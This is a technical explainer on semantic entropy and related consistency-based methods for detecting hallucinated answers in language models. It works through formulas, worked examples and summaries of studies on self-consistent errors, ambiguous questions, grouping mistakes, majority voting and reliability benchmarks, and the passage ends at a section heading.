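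Entropy can be misleading when it is calculated over the wording of answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy of these three strings is 0.94, and it would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". When the two Paris answers are counted as one, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

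The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they add up to 1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the groups.

If s is a sampled answer to question x and C_i is one of the groups, then

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x) \qquad P(C_i \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{\text{all } s} p(s \mid x)}$$

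Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false. Another language model checks this using the question as well as the answers, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. To limit the number of comparisons, the software compares each new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if it matches none of them.

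Many companies hide the probabilities that step 3 needs. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a follow-up published in *Nature*, therefore also use a discrete version. It replaces each group's probability with its share of the M samples:

$$P(C_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\text{number of answers in } C_i}{M}$$

Here is the discrete version for three sets of ten answers:

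| Question | Answers | Right answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra 7, Sydney 2, Melbourne 1 | 7 | 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Name a large Australian city. | Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and Adelaide, 2 each | 10 | 5 × 0.32 = 1.61 |

These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which turn 0.80 nats into 1.16 bits.

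A system that withheld answers with entropy above 0.5 would block the first and third sets but allow the second, even though the second is the only set in which every answer is wrong.

Semantic entropy is calculated for each question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same value. To test the measure, researchers therefore usually sample one extra answer at a low temperature, mark it right or wrong, and check whether the entropy predicts the mark.

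An entropy of 0 also doesn't prove that a model always gives the same answer. A model that answers Sydney 90% of the time will give that answer in all ten samples in 35% of tests.

### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open models with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia questions that the model must answer from memory, while CoQA has questions about a passage the model can read. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Ten sampled answers to a trivia question had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

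Simply counting the groups worked nearly as well on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.79, but less well on CoQA, with 0.66. The researchers checked the grouping by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA.

They averaged −ln P over the groups with equal weight, whereas the *Nature* paper weights each group by its probability. With group probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their method gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, so raw entropies from the two papers aren't comparable.

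Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test, using 400 questions from each of five sets that covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. Some of the questions came with passages, which they removed because the models made too few errors to study when given them. Six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered in full sentences. Each model gave ten answers to each question at temperature 1, used to calculate the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1, which was marked right or wrong.

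Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy of the wording | 0.691 |
| Formula fitted to the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The discrete version did about as well as the full one. The fitted formula needed training questions with known answers, and it did worse when those came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which is an advantage when the correct answers aren't known.

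Long replies need more preparation because they can differ in ways unrelated to whether the model knows the facts. For example, two biographies of the same person may differ only in whether they describe the person's family or job first. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the biographies into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim could have answered. GPT-4 then gave three new answers to each question, and the researchers averaged the entropies over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required 18 new answers per claim.

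### Arbitrary errors and other errors

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes names the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The researchers explicitly exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them.

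The researchers argue that confabulations were a principal category of error in their tests. Their evidence is that semantic entropy beat a formula fitted to internal activations, even though the formula could in principle detect any kind of error. This is weak evidence, because the formula was fitted to only 400 examples per set and may just be a poor detector.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

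The excluded errors are common. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model gives an answer with the same meaning every time. In their test, the model answers once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counts as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers mean the same, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

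They compared two collections of answers with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. In one collection all the errors were self-consistent, and in the other all were inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROCs were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
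| Probe trained on trivia | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. This follows almost directly from the definition: if every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, no right answer can have a lower one, so the AUROC can't be above 0.5. The few scores slightly above 0.5 suggest that some of the measured entropies weren't exactly 0. The drop in the other methods is more informative because the definition doesn't force it. Even the probes, which are trained on the model's internal activations using marked answers, were worse at telling these errors from right answers.

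Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

This means that semantic entropy could get worse as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 10 of each. If both kinds of error are compared with the same right answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the two scores, weighted by the number of errors. With the scores of 0.88 and 0.46, that gives

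$$0.75 \times 0.88 + 0.25 \times 0.46 = 0.78 \qquad 0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.46 = 0.67$$

The large model makes half as many errors, but they are harder to find. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current models.

The low temperature also makes more errors count as self-consistent. A model that answers Sydney 90% of the time and Canberra 10% of the time at temperature 1 will answer Sydney 15 times in a row in 21% of tests. At temperature 0.5, it will answer Sydney 99% of the time, and 15 times in a row in 83% of tests. Some errors that look self-consistent at 0.5 would therefore produce varying answers at a higher temperature.

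### Bringing in a second model

Self-consistent errors often differ from one model to another. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe trained on the second model's activations estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of this probe's score and the score from a probe trained on the first model's activations.

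For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, adding Qwen2.5-14B as a second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87, or from 0.73 to 0.83 when the probes were trained only on trivia. Part of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. When the first model was Qwen2.5-7B, its own probe scored 0.83, a probe on the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.87, and combining the two gave 0.88. But second models with only 3 billion parameters also raised the score slightly, to between 0.84 and 0.85, and greater knowledge is a less likely explanation for that gain.

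The repair requires marked answers and access to the second model's activations, so it loses the main advantage of semantic entropy, which is that anyone can use it on unmarked questions.

### Consistency mistaken for correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that semantic entropy and related methods are clustering algorithms, which can show how tightly a model's answers cluster but not whether those answers are correct. They consider it a category error to use these methods to measure correctness.

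They also show that different methods often rank different questions as most uncertain. They compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B with the 10% that P(True) ranked as most uncertain. Of the questions on at least one list, only 8% were on both. With 1,000 questions, each list would have 100 and they would share about 15, compared with about 10 for two random lists.

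The argument is right that semantic entropy measures consistency, but consistency can still be evidence of correctness. An AUROC of 0.79 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely agreement tracks truth, which varies with the model and the questions. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some question sets, nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong.

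### Questions with several right answers

The ten correct answers about Australian cities show the opposite failure, in which the answers vary but are all right. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, analyze this case mathematically. They write p* for the true distribution of answers to a question and p for the model's distribution, and split the model's total uncertainty into two parts:

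$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{ambiguity of the question}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{the model's error}}$$

When a question has a single right answer, the ambiguity is 0 and the model's error is −ln of the probability it gives to that answer. High entropy guarantees a substantial error, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much on the right answer. Low entropy usually means a small error if the model does well on average, but it doesn't guarantee one, since the model may have put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

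These links no longer hold when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle, and a third of its answers are heat, a third fuel and a third oxygen. Its entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. All three answers are right, and if the true distribution is also an even split, the model's error is 0. If the question had only one right answer and the model split evenly over the same number of answers, its error would be ln 3. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution of answers, one possible true distribution makes the model's error zero and another makes it large, so no formula based only on the model's distribution can distinguish the two cases.

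To test this, they needed questions with known true distributions. They took two existing sets of questions with several answers, 3,021 questions in all, and counted how often each answer appeared with the question's key words in Wikipedia. For a princess in *Frozen*, they found Elsa 188 times and Anna 91 times, which gives 0.67 and 0.33. They then calculated how often the question with the higher semantic entropy was also the one with the larger error. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance:

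| Model | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Several right answers (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

On the most ambiguous questions, some of the measures that they tested did worse than chance.

However, this experiment's definition of error is disputable. A model that answers Elsa 99% of the time and Anna 1% of the time is always right, but its error under the formula is 0.89, because Wikipedia mentions Anna more often than that. The experiment tests whether entropy predicts a mismatch with Wikipedia's frequencies, but most users only want a right answer. This objection doesn't affect the mathematical point that a user who sees an entropy of 1.61 can't tell whether the model is guessing or choosing among good answers.

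A vague question can have the opposite effect. In "What is the capital of Georgia?", Georgia could be the country or the American state, but a model may answer Tbilisi ten times, which gives an entropy of 0. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested several kinds of uncertainty score and found both effects. Uncertainty rose even for correct replies when a question had several valid answers. When a question left out something important, models tended to answer consistently under one interpretation, so their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers.

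Several researchers have tried to separate ambiguity from ignorance. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* rewrites an uncertain question to make it clearer, then samples ten new answers. If the uncertainty drops sharply, the wording probably caused it. This works only when clearer wording would settle the matter, which it wouldn't for the fire triangle. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures how many ways the question can be read instead of sampling answers. This takes less computation, but its average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was only 0.63. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal of ambiguity to semantic uncertainty scores helped predict errors, though it had to train its models on questions that people had already labeled as ambiguous.

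### Grouping mistakes

Semantic entropy also depends on a judgment about which answers match. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave 1 October 1998 and others just 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

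A looser rule would avoid this mistake. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues grouped two answers if at least one entailed the other and they didn't contradict each other. But the result can then depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the samples are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both dates match it, so there is one group and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" contradicts it and starts a second group, so the entropy is 0.64.

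Another approach turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose lists are similar enough. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) used this for answers in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, with a similarity threshold of 0.75 that native speakers helped choose. A low threshold could group a right answer with a wrong one, such as "The capital is Canberra" with "The capital is Sydney", because the sentences are similar.

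The method used to group answers can change the results a lot. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 40% of the questions when he grouped them by shared word pairs, and for 79% when he grouped them by similarity of meaning. Entropy is 0 whenever all the answers fall into one group, so it can't distinguish among those questions, and the second method leaves only about a fifth of the set with entropy above 0.

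*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) summarizes three of the variants that avoid sorting answers into sharp groups. Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity, semantic nearest neighbor entropy combines the similarities between pairs of answers, and semantic density weights differences in meaning by the answers' probabilities. These methods can treat a full date and the year alone as close but not identical, though someone still has to decide how to measure closeness.

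### Temperature and post-training

For the model that gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10 at temperature 1, semantic entropy is 0.90. At temperature 0.5 it falls to 0.59, and at temperature 2 it rises to 1.04. A cutoff on entropy therefore depends on the temperature, just as a confidence threshold does.

There is no agreed best temperature for sampling. A higher temperature produces more varied answers, which helps reveal uncertainty, but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, whereas Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have a fixed temperature that users can't change.

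Post-training can reduce the variety of answers so much that raising the temperature hardly helps. Liu found that all ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B, but for 28.5% with the version trained to be an assistant. In the experiment where 40% of questions had a single group at temperature 1, the share was still 38% at temperature 1.5.

The training method seems to matter. In one series of models based on Mistral, the share of questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after it learned to imitate example answers, and 4.0% after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The model trained on such pairs also had the worst calibration in the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues. But Tulu 3, from another series, had a single group for only 0.5% of questions after similar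 training, so this narrowing of answers isn't inevitable.

This study is limited because Liu worked alone, tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, and relied mainly on questions that invite popular misconceptions. A lack of variety also isn't bad in itself, since a model that knows the capital of Australia should give the same answer ten times.

Tomov and colleagues tested base models and assistants on ordinary trivia. After post-training, the score for semantic entropy fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training can therefore make the measure much worse, but the effect depends on the model.

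### Semantic Energy

Semantic entropy is 0 for every question whose sampled answers all fall into one group. Adjusting the answers' probabilities doesn't separate these questions, because each group's total is still 1. This limits the method Vipulanandan and colleagues propose, which raises or lowers those probabilities according to how unstable they seem. Separating the questions requires other information.

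Ma and colleagues use the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. The conversion depends only on the differences between logits. For two tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 2 and 0. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is still informative, because logits tend to be higher for material that resembles the training data.

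Their score, Semantic Energy, is the average negative logit of the tokens in each answer, added up over the answers in a group C and divided by the number of samples n:

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in C} \frac{1}{T_s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s} -z(s_t)$$

Here T_s is the number of tokens in answer s, and z(s_t) is the logit of its token t. The score depends on both the size of the group and its logits, and a lower score means less uncertainty. If all ten answers agree and their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If only seven agree, with the same average logit, it is −14.

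Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, on a Chinese question set (CSQA) and on TriviaQA. These are the AUROCs:

| | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, single-group questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
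| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on single-group questions because all its scores are tied. Semantic Energy does better, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, but it would still leave many repeated errors undetected.

The experiment also doesn't show that logits are the best way to break the ties, since it compares Semantic Energy only with semantic entropy. Ordinary token probabilities vary within a single group too. Liu found that the average entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60 on his single-group questions, and computing it takes only one answer instead of ten. He used a different model and different questions, so the two results don't show which method is better.

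Semantic Energy also calls for caution on theoretical grounds, because adding the same constant to every logit changes it but not the model's probabilities. The training loss for predicting text depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. Whether that level reflects familiarity has to be tested, and the answer may differ between models. Few outsiders can test this on the leading models, because their makers don't provide logits.

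### Training a model to vary its answers

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, fine-tune the model instead of changing the uncertainty measure. They drew ten answers per question from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, a set of general knowledge questions, and found that all ten were identical for about 12% of the model's wrong answers. They wanted the model to vary its answers more in such cases.

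They used two kinds of training. In the first, the model learns from several paraphrases of the correct answer to each question, instead of the one answer used in ordinary fine-tuning. In the second, it learns to prefer a list of varied paraphrases to a list that repeats nearly the same sentence. Both reward variety in wording, not in meaning. They hoped that a model trained to vary its wording would also give answers that vary in meaning on questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

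On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose, but accuracy often fell:

| | Qwen2.5-7B: AUROC | Accuracy | LLaMA-3-8B: AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.732 | 58.8% | 0.778 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.803 | 48.0% | 0.775 | 55.5% |
| Varied paraphrases | 0.805 | 51.8% | 0.807 | 60.8% |
| Preference for variety | 0.807 | 58.8% | 0.816 | 69.5% |
| Both | 0.839 | 52.8% | 0.810 | 61.0% |

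Training on varied paraphrases also reduced missed errors. With a cutoff that accepted 80% of the right answers, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, the set of real Google searches, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

However, these figures compare the tuned model's entropy with the tuned model's own errors. The original model may have made different ones. This matters because a detector can seem to improve when a model gets worse. Suppose a model makes 20 self-consistent and 20 inconsistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.88, for an overall score of 0.67. If training adds 20 new inconsistent errors and leaves the other scores alone, the overall AUROC rises to

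$$\frac{20 \times 0.46 + 40 \times 0.88}{60} = 0.74$$

None of the old errors has become easier to find. A similar effect could explain why ordinary fine-tuning, which wasn't designed to increase variety, raised Qwen's AUROC by 0.07 while its accuracy fell by 11 points. It is a poor explanation for the preference training, which raised AUROC on TriviaQA for both models without reducing accuracy. That is the most convincing result in the paper, although the gains were smaller or absent on some other datasets. For Mistral-7B on SQuAD, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

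Even then, it isn't clear what the new entropy measures. The original model may have had some internal sign of uncertainty that was hidden by its tendency to repeat itself, and the training may have exposed it. Or the training may have made weakly learned facts less stable, so that the entropy now measures a weakness the training helped create. The entropy could help detect errors in either case, but only in the first would it provide evidence about the original model's uncertainty.

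Li and colleagues began to address this question by testing whether the tuned model's entropy predicts errors in the original model's answers, and they report that it does. This suggests using the original model to answer users, so that tuning doesn't reduce accuracy, and a tuned copy to flag likely errors.

The result still doesn't prove that the warning comes from the original model's hidden uncertainty. Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so an unrelated model's entropy might predict the same errors. A fairer test would compare the tuned copy with an unrelated model of similar size and accuracy, and count only the errors that the original model repeated every time. If the tuned copy predicted those errors no better, it would just be providing a second opinion, which a company could get from an existing model without any training.

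## Consistency across repeats, rewordings, related questions and other models

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another, or with another model's answers, instead of with an answer key. A researcher can repeat a question, reword it, ask a related question whose answer has to be consistent with the first answer, or give the original question to a different model.

The argument from agreement to truth goes like this:

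1. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones.
2. Each answer has a fair chance of being right.
3. Errors are independent, so a mistake in one answer doesn't make the same mistake likelier in another.
4. Two wrong answers will therefore seldom match.
5. So answers that match are probably right.

Suppose two sources are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.6² = 36% of questions and both are wrong on 0.4² = 16%. If a question has k equally likely wrong answers, two wrong answers match one time in k, so

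$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + 0.16/k}$$

| | Answers match | Right when they match |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question (k = 1) | 52% | 69% |
| Ten wrong answers | 38% | 96% |
| Birthday (364 wrong dates) | 36% | 99.9% |
| One source copies the other | 100% | 60% |

If two sources are independent, their agreement about a birthday is almost conclusive. Most of the problems are with premise 3. A question about Australia's capital has hundreds of possible wrong answers, but if everyone who gets it wrong says Sydney, agreement is no stronger evidence than it would be on a yes/no question. And if one source copies the other, their shared answer is still only 60% likely to be right, the same as with one source.

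### What a contradiction proves

Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If a model answers Canberra to one wording of a question and Sydney to another, at least one answer is wrong. This holds as long as the question has one right answer, both wordings ask the same thing, and the facts didn't change in between.

Contradictions therefore limit how accurate a model can be, even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions twice each, and the model changes its answer on 20 of them. At least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong, so its accuracy is at most 90%. More generally, if the most common answer to question i makes up a share m_i of the replies to it, then over N questions with equal numbers of replies

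$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i$$

Agreement on 80 of the 100 pairs doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because the model could have been wrong both times on all 100. Inferring accuracy from agreement requires evidence about how the model's errors are distributed.

### Majority voting

If errors are independent, a majority vote can turn a mediocre source into an excellent one. For yes/no questions, the chance that the majority is right depends on the number of votes as follows:

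| | 1 vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vote is right 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| Each vote is right 40% of the time | 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

With three votes, for example, the majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 0.648. The bottom row shows that voting lowers accuracy if the source is usually wrong.

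A language model's accuracy on a test doesn't show which row applies, because the model may be in the top row on some questions and the bottom row on others. Here are three models that all get 60% of yes/no questions right when they answer once:

| Chance of a right answer | One answer | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 98% |
| 100% on three-fifths of questions, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |
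| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the other half | 60% | 51% |

More samples bring the vote closer to the model's most common answer to each question. For the last model, that answer is wrong on half the questions, so a single sample would be more accurate than the vote.

Voting does help a lot on some tasks. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Xuezhi Wang and colleagues at Google sampled 40 worked solutions to each grade-school math problem and took the most common final answer. The accuracy of PaLM, then Google's largest model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Math fits the premises well because different slips can lead to different answers, such as 34 and 51, while sound solutions all reach the same number, even by different routes. On a set of yes/no questions, where all wrong answers to a question are the same, the gain was only about 6 points,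 though PaLM's higher starting accuracy may also have limited it.

If a model has learned the wrong date for someone's birthday, it may give that date every time, and a vote among its answers will then be unanimous. This can happen because recalling a date doesn't involve separate routes to the answer that could go wrong in different ways.

### Repeating the question

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, was an early method for finding false statements by comparing repeated answers. It came before the extension of semantic entropy to long replies and is simpler than that method. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more from the same prompt at a higher temperature. A language model then checks whether each new passage supports each sentence in the original. If 17 of the 20 don't support a sentence, it scores 17/20 = 0.85. A high score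 means the sentence is probably false.

Manakul and colleagues tested this on biographies GPT-3 wrote of 238 people. Human annotators found something inaccurate in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are inaccurate, so a random ranking of the sentences would have an average precision of 73%. The best version of SelfCheckGPT reached 93%. GPT-3 suited the method because it often made up details, and different ones each time. A false detail that the model repeats in all 20 passages gets a score of 0, as self-consistent errors do under semantic entropy.

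More recent work uses repetition to measure how often a model succeeds at a task it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The exam, which Google DeepMind released in November, has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The right answer can differ within a family, so a model can't pass by repeating the same answer.

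According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the exam's main measure is the share of families of four prompts for which a model answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, giving 16 right answers. The researchers compared this with the share of families that the model solves at least once in four attempts.

Small error rates add up quickly under such a rule. If a model succeeds on 97% of runs and its failures are independent, it succeeds four times in a row with a probability of

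$$0.97^4 = 0.885$$

At 97% per answer, the figure for 16 answers is 0.97¹⁶ = 0.61. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, likewise notes that AI agents may fail most long tasks even if they rarely fail a single step. At 97% per step, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls below half after 23 steps.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and solved every family at least once. On the strict measure, which counts only families solved every time, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the strict measure. The weakest model solved more than 98% of families at least once but only 18.6% every time.

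If Astra's failures were independent, a success rate of 97.8% per answer would have let it complete only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of families. It completed far more, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families. For example, the figures would fit if Astra never failed in 92.4% of families and gave wrong answers 29% of the time in the rest (0.022/0.076 = 0.29). This counts against premise 3, because a mistake on one run makes another more likely on the next. But it helps someone using the model on a familiar task, since a long run of successes suggests that the task isn't one of those the model struggles with.

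Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had failed, as with Humanity's Last Exam, so their exam's failure rates are higher than those for a random sample of easy tasks would be. They ran each candidate seed four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required that a failure look absurd. The error filter isn't extremely severe, because a task that all five models get right 97% of the time would still produce at least one error in 46% of sets of 20 answers.

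People also compare less well with Astra than the exam's name suggests. For each seed, at least three of four human raters answered correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, compared with Astra's 97.8%. If the raters' errors were independent, they would complete only 21% of families. Their errors are probably concentrated in some families too, so the real figure could be much higher, but the 90.8% average is no reason to assume that people would beat Astra on the strict measure.

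The exam's mix of tasks also matters for measuring truth-tracking. Rojas notes that 316 of the 544 prompts include images. Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or paths and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. A model that miscounts objects in an image may still be reliable about facts such as birthdays, and the reverse is also possible.

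### Rewordings and dates

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests consistency over longer periods and on questions that affect people's rights. Its *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. Answers can differ in wording, so an annotator has to decide whether a missing caveat is a material change.

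Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers 22 of these questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive civic topics. Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer.

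Other errors were more common. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different ones. A consistency check would often miss these errors, because a chatbot can repeat the same wrong answer every time, such as giving a Scottish user the English rule.

The right answer can also change over ten weeks. Suppose a benefit payment goes up on day 36 of 70. A chatbot that gives the old figure throughout is consistent, but half its answers are wrong. Another that updates its answer a day late looks less consistent, but it is right on 69 of the 70 days. Full Fact deals with this by grading timeliness and factual accuracy separately from consistency, and by writing its own benchmark answers, which researchers need to judge whether an answer should have changed.

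The design is good at finding faults that a single test would miss, but less suited to estimating how common they are, because 22 questions is a small sample. If a chatbot were inconsistent on one of 22 randomly chosen questions, its true rate of inconsistency could plausibly be anything up to about 23%. Repeating the questions for ten weeks does little to narrow that range, because the questions are still the same 22.

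Rewording a question is a fair test only if the question still means the same thing. Replacing "capital" with "seat of government" leaves the right answer unchanged for Australia but changes it for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. Even with a fair rewording, the always-yes model from the discussion of Nozick would pass on any yes/no question.

### Negations

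A model that always answers yes contradicts itself when asked about a statement and its negation. It answers yes to both "Is 17 prime?" and "Is 17 not prime?", but only the first answer is right. If a test pairs every statement with its negation, the model's accuracy is therefore 50%.

Two consistent answers can both be right or both be wrong. If a model contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, it gets half of those answers right, which adds 5 points to its accuracy. The other 90% of pairs could add anything from 0 to 90 points, so its accuracy must lie between 5% and 95%.

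Testing probes on negated statements can also reveal problems that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta. They trained the probes on statements labeled true or false about subjects such as animals and cities, then tested them on scientific facts. One probe got 82% right, but its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing, when they changed statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

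Training on more data didn't solve the problem. A new probe, trained on all the original statements (including the scientific facts) and 550 negated statements about companies, got only 57% of the negated scientific facts right. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had found some feature that goes with truth in simple positive sentences but not in general, which no one could have told from the 82% alone.

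### Probabilities that fit together

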